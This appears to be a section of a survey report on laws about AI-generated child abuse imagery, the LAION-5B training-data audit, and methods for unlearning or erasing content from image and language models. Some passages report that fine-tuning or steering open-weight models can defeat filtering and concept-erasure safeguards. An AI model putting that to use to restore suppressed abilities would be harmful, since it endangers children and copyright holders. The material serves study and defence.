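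The Act received royal assent on 29 April 2026, but only some of it took effect on 29 June, according to the law firm DWF's briefing *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). The image-generator offence was not yet in force in late August, so developers need to check whether ministers have since set a date. Older UK law bans realistic synthetic images of child abuse. In November 2026, DCMS's *Crackdown on child sexual abuse material* (2026) announced further duties, but these fall on platforms, which must remove users as soon as they share CSAM.

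In the European Union, a 2011 directive requires member states to criminalize CSAM, including realistic images of children who don't exist. States may exempt realistic images that someone makes and keeps only for private use, if no real abuse material went into making them and there is no risk that they will spread. The law in a country that uses this option is close to the American position after *Anderegg*.

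The European Commission proposed a stricter directive on child sexual abuse in February 2024, and in June 2025 the European Parliament voted to extend it to AI systems designed or adapted mainly for these crimes. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that traces such material, found more AI-made abuse images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, and then called on the EU to act. The AI Act's ban on nudifier applications partly overlaps with the proposed directive.

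### The LAION-5B audit

A developer can have CSAM in its training data without knowing it. LAION-5B, published by a German nonprofit in 2022, is a list of more than five billion links to images on the web, with captions. Stability AI used it to train Stable Diffusion.

In December 2023, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) reported an audit of the part of the dataset that LAION's classifier had rated most likely to be sexual. US law did not allow Thiel, a researcher at the Stanford Internet Observatory, to collect and look through suspected images, so software such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA compared the images' digital fingerprints with those of known abuse material. PhotoDNA's fingerprints still match after resizing and small edits. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which can lawfully handle the material, helped confirm the matches.

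The audit identified 3,226 suspected entries, of which outside organizations confirmed 1,008. About one in every 1.8 million entries in the dataset was suspect, so a developer spot-checking a few thousand images would almost certainly have missed them. The true number was probably higher. SiliconANGLE's *Researchers find child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B AI training dataset* (2023) notes that the researchers checked only a subset of the files, and fingerprint matching mostly finds images that somebody has already reported. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* reports that the known images came from many sources, so blocking a few notorious websites would not have kept them out.

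LAION had published only links to pictures, but anyone who trained on the dataset had to download the pictures. Thiel told 404 Media that people with the full dataset "absolutely have CSAM" unless they had taken extraordinary measures. LAION took the dataset offline. According to Fortune (2023), the Stanford team advised anyone who had built training sets from LAION-5B to delete them or work with intermediaries to clean them.

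In August 2024 LAION published a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, with about 5.5 billion entries. It matched its links and image fingerprints against lists from the IWF, the Canadian centre and Stanford, and removed 2,236 links, including the 1,008 confirmed ones. LAION called this an upper bound on the illegal images still reachable through the old list, because many of the links were probably dead. People with an older copy can compare it with the new one and delete the entries that were removed.

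Cleaning the list did not change the models that developers had already trained. The Stanford report also recommended withdrawing an early version of Stable Diffusion that lacked adequate safeguards. The company Runway removed its copy of that model from a popular hosting site in August 2024, after people had been downloading the weights for almost two years. It described the removal as routine retirement of old research models.

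### Two lawful subjects, one illegal picture

Training a model on a dataset with no illegal images would not guarantee that its outputs are legal. An image model that has seen astronauts and horses can draw an astronaut riding a horse, although no such photograph exists, an ability researchers call concept fusion. A model trained on ordinary pictures of children and lawful adult pornography might combine the two subjects in the same way.

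Nobody can study that combination directly without breaking the law, so researchers use harmless substitutes. Kale and colleagues trained small image models on photographs of celebrities' faces. One training set contained blonde people without glasses and people with other hair colours wearing glasses, but no blonde people wearing glasses. The models could still generate blonde people wearing glasses.

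How often the generated images combined blonde hair and glasses depended on the number of pictures of people in glasses. With 4,000 pictures of blonde people and 750 of people in glasses, about 0.1% of the generated images combined the two. With 1,000 pictures of people in glasses, the share rose to 1.5%, a fifteenfold increase from a third more of those pictures. This suggests that a developer might prevent fusion without removing every picture of a subject, as long as the number left is below the threshold.

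A second experiment, with black hair, is much less encouraging. The researchers steered the models towards the combination, and the models produced it 27% of the time with 250 pictures of glasses and about 9% of the time with only 64. The two experiments used different hair colours, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, someone who wants a combination may be able to get it easily even if it hardly ever appears by chance.

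The nonprofits Thorn and All Tech Is Human recommend keeping pictures of children out of datasets that include adult sexual content, and companies including OpenAI, Meta and Google have pledged to follow their recommendations. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) tested whether removing children from the training data would prevent a model from generating such material, using a child wearing glasses as a substitute for the forbidden image.

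They first compared more than 20 automatic ways of detecting children in captioned images. The best one found 94% of the images that showed children. If 1% of a five-billion-image dataset showed children, that method would miss three million of those images.

They then trained models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered data and asked people to judge the results. They measured difficulty by the number of prompts someone would need, using the same formula as for repeated attempts to extract a passage from a book. After filtering, at most 12 prompts were enough to generate an image of a child wearing glasses with high probability. For example, if each prompt works 22% of the time, 12 prompts give about a 95% chance of at least one success.

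The filtered models needed more prompts, and the children they drew looked at least six years older. But further training on pictures of children removed most of this protection, and it could enable even a model trained on perfectly filtered data to draw them. Creţu and colleagues conclude that current filtering gives limited protection for closed models and none for open-weight ones. Filtering also made the models worse at lawful requests. For example, they had trouble drawing playgrounds, and when asked for a "woman" or a "mother" they were less likely to draw a young one.

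The two studies complement each other. The second does not isolate fusion, because the 6% of child images that a filter misses may include some children wearing glasses. The celebrity experiment does isolate it, because its training data contained no examples of the combination, but its models were small and generated only faces. Neither study measures how readily a model would combine the forbidden pair. Glasses are a minor addition to a face, and other combinations could be easier or harder.

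A developer that wants to prevent fusion by filtering the training data has to remove children, sexual material or both. Creţu and colleagues chose to remove children, partly because sexually explicit conduct is hard to define, a difficulty that *Miller* leaves to juries. LAION instead offered a stricter version of its cleaned dataset that leaves out most of the material its classifier rated as sexual.

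### Does CSAM require exact unlearning?

Kale and colleagues write that "CSAM requires exact unlearning" when a model has already learned from illegal images. They mean a strict guarantee that the images have no effect on the model's output. Exact unlearning involves retraining all or part of the model so that the result is what training without those images would have produced. The researchers reject methods that need less computation and edit a finished model to erase a subject, because hostile prompts can defeat them and because they guarantee only that the model has probably lost the knowledge.

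There is a good case for retraining a model without child sexual abuse images. Some of the images record the abuse of identifiable people, and a survivor can reasonably object to a company using weights shaped by that record, however slightly. If the model has memorized one of the images, retraining without it also ends the risk that the model will reproduce it. And since a developer can't lawfully check the forbidden output, a guarantee from the training process matters more here than for song lyrics.

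But "requires" reflects the researchers' view of what developers should do. The US statutes ban possessing and distributing images, and they don't specify how developers must treat weights influenced by such images. The closest precedents are the FTC's orders to delete whole models built from improperly obtained data.

The greater difficulty is that exact unlearning does not address fusion. Suppose a developer discarded a model trained on LAION-5B and trained a new one on the cleaned version. This would be exact unlearning if LAION had caught every illegal image. But the new model would still have learned from an enormous number of lawful pictures, some of children and some of adult sexual content. Thiel thought the illegal images in the original dataset had probably influenced the models trained on it, but that one could not infer from their number that they added much to the models' ability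 to combine the two subjects. Thiel was more worried about repeated copies of the same image, which reinforce a particular victim's likeness.

The models in the celebrity experiment were trained on no images of blonde people in glasses, so there was nothing to unlearn, yet they still generated the combination. Kale and colleagues list this fusion as a separate unsolved problem and mention it as another route to illegal output. Their demand is therefore best understood as addressing the images already in the training data. To keep the model from producing new ones, the developer also has to leave a whole subject out of the training data, suppress the combination, or both.

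Exact unlearning also depends on knowing which images to remove. A developer who retrained without the 1,008 confirmed images after the Stanford audit would have had to retrain again when LAION's list grew to 2,236.

### Why most developers can't test for it

A developer that blocks song lyrics can check the block by asking for song lyrics. The equivalent check for CSAM would be a crime in the US if it succeeded, and possibly even if it failed, because section 1466A also punishes attempts. Kale and colleagues summarize who may do what, mainly under US law:

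| | Hold CSAM | Use fingerprints of it | Train on it | Generate it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General public | No | No | No | No |
| AI developers and providers | Only in limited cases | Yes | Only in limited cases | No |
| Reporting hotlines, such as NCMEC | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Law enforcement | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

So even the hotlines, which lawfully store the real material, can't test what a model will generate. The police can, but may lack the money or expertise. *Anderegg* does not protect an employee at a company's office. A tester also can't know beforehand whether the model will draw an imaginary child or a recognizable real one. Reviewing the results would also be traumatic.

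Developers therefore report either testing harmless substitutes or avoiding such tests, and outsiders can see little of what they do. Kale and colleagues looked for public safety documents for 14 widely used image and video generators. Five had none, and only the documents for OpenAI's two Sora models discussed CSAM. The researchers caution that a company may have safeguards it hasn't described.

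The UK is changing its law to address the problem. Hanson (2025), a Home Office minister, explained in a letter to another peer that developers could not tell when their safeguards failed or verify that a fix worked. The new Act lets ministers give authorized testers a defence to listed offences while they check whether a technology can produce prohibited material. The list covers obscenity, extreme pornography and some intimate-image offences as well as CSAM. The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* names AI developers and charities such as the IWF as possible testers. Ministers can attach conditions to an authorization, charge fees and create offences for breaches.

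Ministers have had the power to set up this scheme since 29 June 2026, but it protects nobody until they make regulations and authorize particular testers. The UK government's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum* specifies that both Houses of Parliament must first approve a draft of the regulations. The defence would apply only to offences under UK law, so an authorized company that ran the same tests in California could still be prosecuted there.

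## Taking the data out: filtering, retraining and certified deletion

Every removal starts with a search of the training files. A known file is easy to find, but it is much harder to find every copy of a work, every trace of a person, or everything that shows a subject that is hard to define.

### Searching the training data

If the developer knows a file's web address or fingerprint, a program can look for it among billions of entries, as LAION did when it removed suspected abuse images from its list. A search for an exact fingerprint misses copies that someone has cropped or saved in another format. Similarly, a developer who searches text for Susan's ten-digit phone number, with and without spaces, brackets and a country code, can still miss it in a scanned letter.

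To find copies of a novel, developers look for long runs of matching words. This catches pirated editions with different formatting but misses translations. A program set to look for whole books will also miss quotations scattered through reviews and fan sites. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, suggest grouping works by content or author and leaving out the whole group, though they accept that any such grouping will be approximate.

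A person is harder to find in a training dataset than a book is, because people share names, writers misspell them, and many photographs have no caption. A local news story may describe "the baker's eldest daughter" without naming her. Searching for a face means running face recognition on everyone in the dataset, which creates another privacy problem.

People may disagree about what counts as an example of a subject. *Opt-In Art* (2024) describes an attempt to train an image model on photographs without art. The researchers began with a collection of ordinary camera pictures, yet 315 out of 10,000 contained some artwork, such as a tapestry, a sculpture or a logo. They removed pictures whose captions mentioned art, then removed more using software that scores how well a picture matches a phrase. When they checked the result by hand, 72 out of 10,000 pictures still contained art. This was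 about three quarters fewer than before, but at that rate a dataset of ten million pictures would still include 72,000 with art in them. The task was also easier because the collection contained little art to begin with. The researchers estimate that about a third of the pictures used to train an early version of Stable Diffusion contain art.

An incomplete search can still be useful. Memorization depends heavily on repetition, so a developer that finds and removes nine of a novel's ten copies may stop the model from memorizing it. But the tenth copy will still influence the weights, so the developer can't claim to have deleted the novel.

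### Retraining from scratch

After deleting the files, the developer can retrain the model from random weights. The deleted data then has no influence on the new model, because no training step has used it. This holds only if nothing carries over from the old model. Starting from the old model's saved weights, or training on text it generated, would bring back some of the influence.

Reversing only the training steps that used the deleted data doesn't work, though it would take less computation than full retraining. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) explains that each step depends on all the earlier ones, so without Susan's sentence, every later step would have been slightly different. Training is also partly random, for instance in the order of the data, so two runs on the same files give different weights, and no single set of weights is the correct result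 of a deletion. The paper instead requires that the method produce each possible model with the same probability as training without the data would. This is called exact unlearning, and full retraining achieves it by definition.

The obvious drawback of retraining is its cost. *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay, 2026) adds that model owners often no longer have all of the original training data. A developer with thousands of requests will realistically collect them and leave the data out of its next model. Until then the old model stays in use, and if its weights are public, people can keep using it indefinitely. Whether an outsider can verify the retraining is a separate problem.

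### Sharded training

Bourtoule and colleagues devised a cheaper route to exact unlearning called SISA, for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training. With the settings from their main experiments, it works like this:

1. Divide the training data at random into 20 shards, putting each item in only one.
2. Divide each shard into 50 slices.
3. Train a separate model on each shard. Start with the first slice, then add the second, and so on, saving the weights before each addition.
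4. To classify something, run it through all 20 models and take a majority vote.
5. To delete an item, take it out of its slice, go back to the weights saved before that slice, and retrain that one model from there.

The other 19 models never used the item, so one deletion means retraining on at most 5% of the data. The slices reduce the retraining a little further. The developer repeats all of the shard's training if the item was in the first slice, very little if it was in the last, and about two thirds on average.

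The savings shrink quickly as requests accumulate. If the developer handles 20 random deletions together, some will fall in the same shard, and the expected number of shards affected is

20 × (1 − (19/20)²⁰) ≈ 12.8.

So 20 deletions, perhaps out of millions of items, mean retraining about 13 of the 20 models, and 60 deletions mean retraining about 19. Bourtoule and colleagues likewise found that sharding stops saving time once there are about three times as many requests as shards. A developer that can predict the requests can retrain fewer models, for example by putting all of one publisher's books in the same shard in case the licence ends.

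They compared SISA with full retraining on three classification tasks:

| Task | Deletions | Speed-up | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping records | 8 | 4.63 times | Under 2 percentage points |
| Photographs of house numbers | 18 | 2.45 times | Under 2 percentage points |
| ImageNet, with 1,000 kinds of object | 39 | 1.36 times | 19.45 percentage points |

Accuracy fell because each model learned from only a twentieth of the data, which is too little for a hard task. Starting from an already trained model cut the accuracy loss on hard tasks to about 2 points. But if someone wanted data removed from that starting model, the developer would have to retrain it too, and in a chatbot nearly all the data goes into the starting model.

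The developer has to choose SISA before training, because ordinary training mixes the influence of all the data into one model, which can't be divided into shards afterwards.

SISA also doesn't suit generative models well. Twenty models can vote on whether a picture shows a cat, but if asked for an essay, each would write a different one. *Machine Unlearning in Learned Databases* (2023) avoids this problem for artificial database records by generating some with each model and pooling them. A chatbot could average the models' probabilities for the next token, but it would have to run all 20 models for every token.

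The guarantee also requires that people not choose what to delete because of what they saw in the released model, a condition *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021) examines. If researchers publish an attack that exposes certain patients, and those patients then ask for deletion, their requests depend on the old model, so the original proof no longer applies. Drawing the shards independently of one another makes it possible to prove a guarantee for this case too.

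### Certified removal

Certified removal relaxes the demand for an identical result. The developer edits the trained model and proves that the outcome is close to what retraining would have given. Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, define "close" like this:

e^(−ε) ≤ P(the edited model is in T) / P(the retrained model is in T) ≤ e^ε

Here T is any set of possible models, such as all models that complete "Susan's phone number is" correctly. The inequality must hold for every T, every dataset and every deleted item. The probabilities come from the randomness in training and editing.

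The parameter ε sets how far the two probabilities may differ. At ε = 0 they are equal, which is exact unlearning. At ε = 1 they may differ by a factor of about 2.7 in either direction. If a retrained model had a one in ten billion chance of producing Susan's number, the edited model's chance would be at most about 2.7 in ten billion. Even ε = 5, a factor of about 148, would leave her well protected. A looser version adds a small probability δ to each bound.

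Guo and colleagues achieve this for simple models such as logistic regression, which predicts a yes-or-no answer from a weighted sum. Training finds the weights that give the smallest error. Plotted against the weights, the error forms a smooth bowl with one lowest point. Deleting an item from the training data moves that point slightly. The method estimates the new lowest point from the bowl's slope and curvature, then moves the weights there in a single step.

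The estimate has a small error, which could reveal something about the deleted item. To mask the error, the developer must have added random noise during the original training, so this method also requires planning ahead. The errors add up over successive deletions, and eventually the developer has to retrain.

Almost none of this carries over to a large generative model. Its error has many low points instead of one, and training usually stops before reaching any of them. The curvature calculation needs an entry for every pair of weights, or 64 billion billion entries for a model with 8 billion weights. For neural networks, Guo and colleagues edit only a simple final layer. The layers beneath it must be trained either on public data, which the guarantee doesn't cover, or with a method that is already private.

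Alkhatib and colleagues criticize certified methods because a small change in a model's weights can greatly change its outputs. This is a fair objection to methods that only keep the weights close to those of a retrained model, but it doesn't apply to Guo and colleagues' inequality, because T can be a set of models defined by their outputs. A stronger objection is that even a perfectly retrained model may produce the unwanted output.

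### What recent theory says about cheaper deletion

Many methods for large models use only the finished weights and the data to be forgotten. Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026), in *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization*, prove that such methods can't always match retraining. In a simplified version of their argument, a program learns only the smallest number in its training data. Trained on 3, 5 and 9, it stores 3, and trained on 3, 8 and 9, it also stores 3. If someone asks to delete 3, the correct result is 5 in the first case and 8 in the second. But the stored model and the request are the same in both cases, so no method that uses only these can give the right result in both.

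A model could support such deletions only by storing more about its data. In one of Radić and colleagues' examples, being ready to delete any 100 items requires storing roughly 100 times as much information as ordinary training does. That would be an odd way to protect privacy, since the model would have to memorize more of its data. The alternative is to keep the training data, or records of the training, outside the model. The original developer may be able to do this, but a company that downloaded an open-weight model usually can't. Radić and colleagues have not worked out the bounds for today's large models, so some deletions may still be possible in those models.

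Xie, Zhang and Li (2026), in *Efficient machine unlearning with minimax optimality*, report a more encouraging result for someone who also has a small sample of the remaining data. For models that minimize squared error, they give a method and prove that no other can be substantially more accurate. Its error grows with the share of data forgotten and with how much that data differs from the rest. But their aim is to correct a model skewed by bad data, and they don't require the corrected model to be independent of the deleted data. They also assume that the forgotten items far outnumber the model's weights, whereas Susan wants one sentence removed from a model with billions of weights.

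### Limiting influence from the start

Differential privacy limits the influence of every record during training, before anyone asks for a deletion. It uses the same form of inequality as certified deletion, but compares models trained with and without any one record. In practice, the training program caps how much one example can change the weights at each step and adds random noise.

Guo and colleagues point out that a model trained this way already meets the definition of certified removal, so the developer can respond to a deletion request without changing the model. Bourtoule and colleagues reply that this isn't deletion, because the record still has a small influence on the model. Only ε = 0 would eliminate that influence, and then the model couldn't learn anything from its data. They are right if the law requires provable deletion, but a small ε may be enough if it only requires that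 nobody can recover Susan's number.

But the guarantee covers only one record. If her number occurs in k records, the factor grows from e^ε to e^(kε). With ε = 1, ten copies give a factor of about 22,000, so a one-in-ten-billion guess is still very unlikely to succeed. Twenty copies give a factor of about 485 million, which raises the guaranteed limit on the chance of producing her number to about 5%. The developer therefore has to find duplicates even with differential privacy. Guo and colleagues also noted that most differentially private models lost significant accuracy, even with a large ε.

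### Near access-freeness

Vyas and colleagues adapted this idea to copyright. In US law, infringement requires both access to the work and substantial similarity to it. They therefore compare a model's outputs with those of a "safe" model trained without access to the work. A model is k-near access-free if, for every copyrighted work C, prompt x and output y,

p(y | x) ≤ 2^k × safe_C(y | x).

With k = 10, the model is at most 1,024 times as likely as the safe model to produce any given text. A model that was not trained on a particular novel has almost no chance of writing a page of it, so even a thousandfold increase leaves copying very unlikely.

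One way to build such a model is to split the data in two, with each work in only one half, and train a model on each half. For every possible output, the system takes the lower of the two models' probabilities, then scales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose each model outputs a different memorized poem half the time and the same ordinary text otherwise. Each poem has zero probability under the other model, so the combined system outputs only the ordinary text.

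This is much closer to suppression than to removal, because each poem is still in the weights of one of the models. Vyas and colleagues say that a model could hold its entire training set and still not infringe copyright, as long as it never output anything similar. The Munich court would disagree. Vyas and colleagues also explain that privacy needs a stricter rule because a few bits of information can disclose a diagnosis, while a few bits of a novel are not enough to infringe its copyright.

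### Can copyright be reduced to privacy?

*Can Copyright be Reduced to Privacy?* (Elkin-Koren, Hacohen and colleagues, 2023) argues that differential privacy and near access-freeness fit copyright badly. Both treat any strong influence from a work as suspect, but copyright law allows a great deal of influence. Anyone may use works in the public domain, or the ideas, facts and methods in protected ones. Parodies and short quotations are often lawful too.

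The method with two models can suppress more than copied text. If a song occurs in only one half of the data, only the model trained on that half can write a good parody of it. Taking the lower of the two models' probabilities suppresses the parody along with the lyrics, and it would also suppress a fact reported in only one book.

They also think these measures can be too lenient. The photographer Lynn Goldsmith licensed her portrait of Prince as a reference for a single illustration by Andy Warhol, who made 16 works from it. A model trained on Warhol's pictures could reproduce what was original in Goldsmith's photograph even if the photograph was not in its training data. Removing her file would not prevent this, so a model trained without it could be labelled "safe" and still copy her work.

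Cohen (2025), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, calls part of this objection a straw man, because nobody proposes to replace copyright law with a formula. The aim is a condition sufficient to prevent copying. A condition that is too strict blocks some lawful outputs, which is a lesser problem than being too lenient and failing altogether. Cohen therefore takes the Warhol problem seriously, and proves that near access-freeness can fail even when that problem doesn't arise.

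One proof uses a contrived model that works like a lookup table. Given a description of a book's ideas, it outputs the book's text if the book is in its half of the data. The other model was not trained on the book but gives every text some tiny probability. The lower of the two probabilities is therefore tiny for the book and zero for everything else. After scaling, the book's probability is 1, so the system outputs it every time. The permitted k for that prompt is enormous, so the formula holds but doesn't prevent the copying.

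Fixing k at a small value doesn't solve the problem, because each reply can still leak k bits. At one bit per reply, a user could reconstruct a half-megabyte novel in about four million replies. Few people would bother, but the definition still allows copying this way.

Cohen's repair borrows from clean-room design, in which engineers who have never seen a rival's product build a compatible one from a description. Cohen calls a user blameless if their chance of copying would be at most β when using a model trained without a certain work or anything derived from it. The goal is to keep the same user's chance of copying with the real model below a chosen limit κ.

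Cohen proves that differentially private training achieves this if the dataset is "golden", meaning that no more than one item in it derives from any copyrighted work. Leaving out small terms, the bound is

κ ≈ e^ε × N × β,

where N is the number of copyrighted works that the dataset draws on. Cohen guesses that a careful user could achieve a β of one in a million or one in a billion. With ε = 5, N = 20,000 and the lower figure, the chance of copying is at most about 0.3%. With one in a million, the bound is above 100% and guarantees nothing.

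The repair resolves the Warhol objection only if the developer traces every derivative work, which is the hardest search of all. Cohen thinks this is feasible, though expensive, for tens of thousands of items, but "hopeless" for the data needed to train a large model from scratch. No one can check whether a user is blameless, either. Cohen's proposal for handling disputes is more practical. The provider would pay for infringement if the copied work appears too often in its training data, which experts could establish by examining the files.

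### What CommonCanvas still draws

CommonCanvas shows that developers can build a good image model from licensed pictures. According to *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), its training set had roughly 70 million Creative Commons images, less than 3% of the size of LAION's. In human evaluations, its largest model performed about as well as Stable Diffusion 2.

Yet the model generates Mickey Mouse, and Alkhatib and colleagues also generated Spider-Man, Darth Vader and Iron Man with a version of it. The photographers could license their pictures but not the characters in them. The earliest version of Mickey has been in the US public domain since 2024, but the other three characters are still protected.

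Retraining CommonCanvas without unlicensed files would change nothing, because it was trained on none. To satisfy Disney, the developer would have to find every Mickey costume, toy and T-shirt in 70 million pictures, and the art search shows how many a program might miss. Certified removal would not help either. If a model retrained without a particular photograph would still draw Mickey almost every time, a small ε requires the edited model to do so nearly as often, so a developer that stopped it from drawing Mickey would break the guarantee.

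Even a thorough removal of a subject may not last. *Opt-In Art* found that a model trained almost entirely without art could learn an artist's style from a few examples, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can supply them. A model can also combine subjects it learned separately, which is called concept fusion and worries child-safety researchers.

### What each law gains from removal

Removing training data matters most for child sexual abuse material, because no change to the model can substitute for deleting the images. A developer that also wants to end the images' influence on the weights needs exact unlearning, because certified removal and differential privacy both allow a little influence to remain.

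Deleting Susan's sentence from the files directly meets part of her erasure request. For the model's weights, differential privacy may suit the GDPR better than retraining because, as long as the developer deals with duplicates, it also protects people who never complain.

Removing training data helps a copyright owner most where courts treat memorized text as a copy. Retraining without a book and its duplicates is the surest way to comply with the Munich rulings. Near access-freeness helps only with outputs. Neither method helps the owner of a character much.

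Data removal is least useful for enforcing likeness law. Removing an actor's photographs may make the model worse at drawing her from her name alone, but not at drawing her from an uploaded picture. If she later licenses her face to a studio, the developer will have to put the photographs back into the training data.

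## Changing the weights so that the model stops producing something

CommonCanvas draws Mickey Mouse even though its developers had no unlicensed files to delete. A developer facing Disney's complaint could instead name the character and train the finished model a little further until it stops drawing him. Editing the weights this way takes minutes or hours and often doesn't require searching the training data. It also works on phone numbers, passages of text and whole topics, so it is the usual candidate for a shared mechanism.

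### Concept erasure in image models

Image generators such as Stable Diffusion start from random noise and clean it up in a few dozen steps. At each step the model predicts which part of the unfinished picture is noise, and the program subtracts some of it. The prompt changes the prediction. To isolate the effect of the words "Van Gogh", you can run the model twice on the same unfinished picture, with and without the words, and take the difference:

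ε(x, c, t) − ε(x, t)

Here ε is the predicted noise, x is the unfinished picture, c is the concept and t is the step. Image generators normally exaggerate this difference to make the picture follow the prompt more closely.

Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, use the same difference to push the other way. They want a new model that is less likely to produce a picture the more it looks like the concept:

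P_new(x) ∝ P_old(x) / P_old(c | x)^η

P_old(c | x) is the probability, according to the original model, that picture x shows concept c, and η sets the strength of the erasure. By Bayes' rule, P_old(c | x) is proportional to P_old(x | c) / P_old(x). Taking logarithms turns the divisions into subtractions. The next step is to take gradients, which give the direction in which each probability rises fastest. In a diffusion model these gradients correspond to noise predictions, so the formula becomes a target for the edited model:

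ε_new(x, c, t) = ε_old(x, t) − η [ε_old(x, c, t) − ε_old(x, t)]

When a prompt includes "Van Gogh", the edited model should therefore move away from whatever those words used to add. One update works like this:

1. Keep a frozen copy of the original model.
2. Give the model being edited the prompt "Van Gogh" and let it clean up random noise as far as a randomly chosen step.
3. Run the frozen copy on that unfinished picture, once with the name and once without.
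4. Combine the two predictions into a target, using the formula.
5. Run the edited model with the name, measure how far its prediction is from the target, and shift its weights slightly to reduce the gap.

Suppose one value in the frozen copy's prediction is 0.30 without the name and 0.50 with it. The name adds 0.20, so with η = 1 the target is 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10. The edited model starts at 0.50, and one update moves it a little towards 0.10. Gandikota and colleagues make 1,000 such updates and use no paintings.

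The result depends on which weights the program changes. If it changes only the layers through which the prompt enters the model, an artist's style disappears mainly when the prompt names the artist, and other styles hardly change. If it changes the other layers, the style fades even when the prompt doesn't mention it. Gandikota and colleagues recommend changing the prompt layers to remove an artist's style and the other layers to remove nudity.

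In one study, 13 participants rated from 1 to 5 how likely it was that a picture came from the same artist as five real works. The original model's imitations averaged 3.21 and the edited model's 1.12, while genuine works by the artist scored only 3.85. For nudity, the researchers ran 4,703 prompts designed to draw out inappropriate images. The original model produced 796 images with exposed body parts, and the edited one produced 134. Stable Diffusion 2.0, the product of an expensive retraining on data without explicit images, produced 417, so the short edit suppressed nudity better on this test.

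The method is still a standard baseline, used for example in *FlowErase-RL* (2026), which deals with a newer type of image model.

### Why a celebrity is easier to erase than nudity

Moon, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark*, compared seven methods on 33 targets, with about 10,000 prompts for each. They measured how often each target still appeared, and how often the edited model could still draw the 100 dictionary words that an image-matching program rated closest to that target.

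The table shows results before and after editing with Gandikota and colleagues' method and with UCE. UCE calculates new values for the prompt-handling weights directly, in less than a minute.

| Target | Target appears, concept erasure | Target appears, UCE | Related subjects drawn, concept erasure | Related subjects drawn, UCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrities | 62.8% → 8.5% | 62.8% → 0.1% | 48.2% → 20.4% | 48.2% → 37.1% |
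| Artists' styles | 63.8% → 9.8% | 63.8% → 36.3% | 69.8% → 38.4% | 69.8% → 69.6% |
| Characters | 68.3% → 4.7% | 68.3% → 3.4% | 57.8% → 32.9% | 57.8% → 50.3% |
| "Not safe for work" content | 64.7% → 34.3% | 64.7% → 60.3% | 60.9% → 12.4% | 60.9% → 57.1% |

The celebrity figures are the most reliable, because they come from face-recognition software that is about 98% accurate. The figures for characters and styles come from a general vision model that was right only about 83% of the time.

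No method did best on everything, and none got unsafe content below 27%. Moon and colleagues suspect that too many different words can lead to unsafe content. Users usually ask for a celebrity by name, but a prompt can imply nudity or violence without using any word that a developer thought to erase. Similarly, one method left celebrities in 2.2% of pictures from English prompts, but in 12.8% when the researchers translated the prompts into five other European languages.

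### What disappears along with the target

After Moon and colleagues used Gandikota and colleagues' method to erase Pikachu, the model's success rate fell from 80% to 20% for drawing a banana, from 90% to 30% for Mickey Mouse, and from 90% to 20% for the yellow Minions. Pikachu is both yellow and a cartoon character, and the edit weakened those features wherever they occurred.

Gandikota and colleagues found the same problem when they erased ten kinds of everyday object, one at a time. On average, a classifier's accuracy on pictures of the erased object fell from 78.2% to 12.6%, but its accuracy on the other nine also fell, from 78.2% to 63.2%. Erasing the French horn worked almost perfectly but did the most damage, cutting accuracy on the other objects from 75.8% to 49.4%. Erasing churches did less damage but largely failed, sometimes removing only the crosses from the buildings.

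A developer can reduce the damage by choosing a weaker edit. When Gandikota and colleagues erased nudity at three strengths, they got this trade-off:

| Strength (η) | Nudity removed | Loss of accuracy on ordinary objects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 7% |
| 3 | 88% | 14% |
| 10 | 92% | 34% |

An edit can also remove too much and too little at once, as Amara, Humayun and colleagues found in *Erasing More Than Intended?* (2025). When they erased an artist with the same method, accuracy on that artist fell from 72.3% to 15.1%, but it was still 61.9% with reworded or synonymous prompts. Accuracy on similar artists, who were not meant to be erased, fell from 69.0% to 40.3%. A more aggressive method, Receler, reduced it to 22.8%. Amara and colleagues, most of them at Google, concluded that many of these techniques were not ready for real-world use.

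### Negative preference optimization in language models

The obvious way to suppress a text in a language model is gradient ascent, which runs training in reverse, shifting the weights to make the text less probable. It has no natural stopping point, because a probability can always get smaller. Training keeps changing the weights just as strongly after the model has stopped producing the text, which damages the model's other abilities until it writes gibberish. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, call this catastrophic collapse.

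Their alternative, negative preference optimization (NPO), eases off as it succeeds. It adapts a technique for training chatbots on pairs of replies, one good and one bad. NPO uses only bad examples, namely the texts to suppress. Training reduces this quantity, averaged over those texts:

loss = (2/β) × log(1 + (p_new / p_old)^β)

Here p_old and p_new are the probabilities that the original and edited models give the text, and β controls how soon the pressure eases. The loss falls as p_new falls, but it can never go below zero. Compared with gradient ascent, the push on each text is multiplied by

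w = 2 p_new^β / (p_new^β + p_old^β).

At the start the two probabilities are equal, so w = 1 and the push is the same as in gradient ascent. If β = 0.1 and the probability of the sentence with Susan's number has fallen to one ten-billionth of its original value, w is about 0.18, so less than a fifth of the push remains. For a simple kind of model, Zhang and colleagues prove that gradient ascent moves the weights away from their starting point in proportion to the number of updates, while NPO moves them only in proportion to the logarithm of that number.

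Developers usually combine NPO with ordinary training on text that the model should remember. Zhang and colleagues tested this on TOFU, a collection of questions and answers about 200 invented authors. They trained a model on all 200, tried to make it forget some, and compared it with a model trained only on the others. When they targeted 10% of the authors, only NPO with this extra training produced a model that passed a statistical test of similarity to the comparison model while keeping most of its usefulness.

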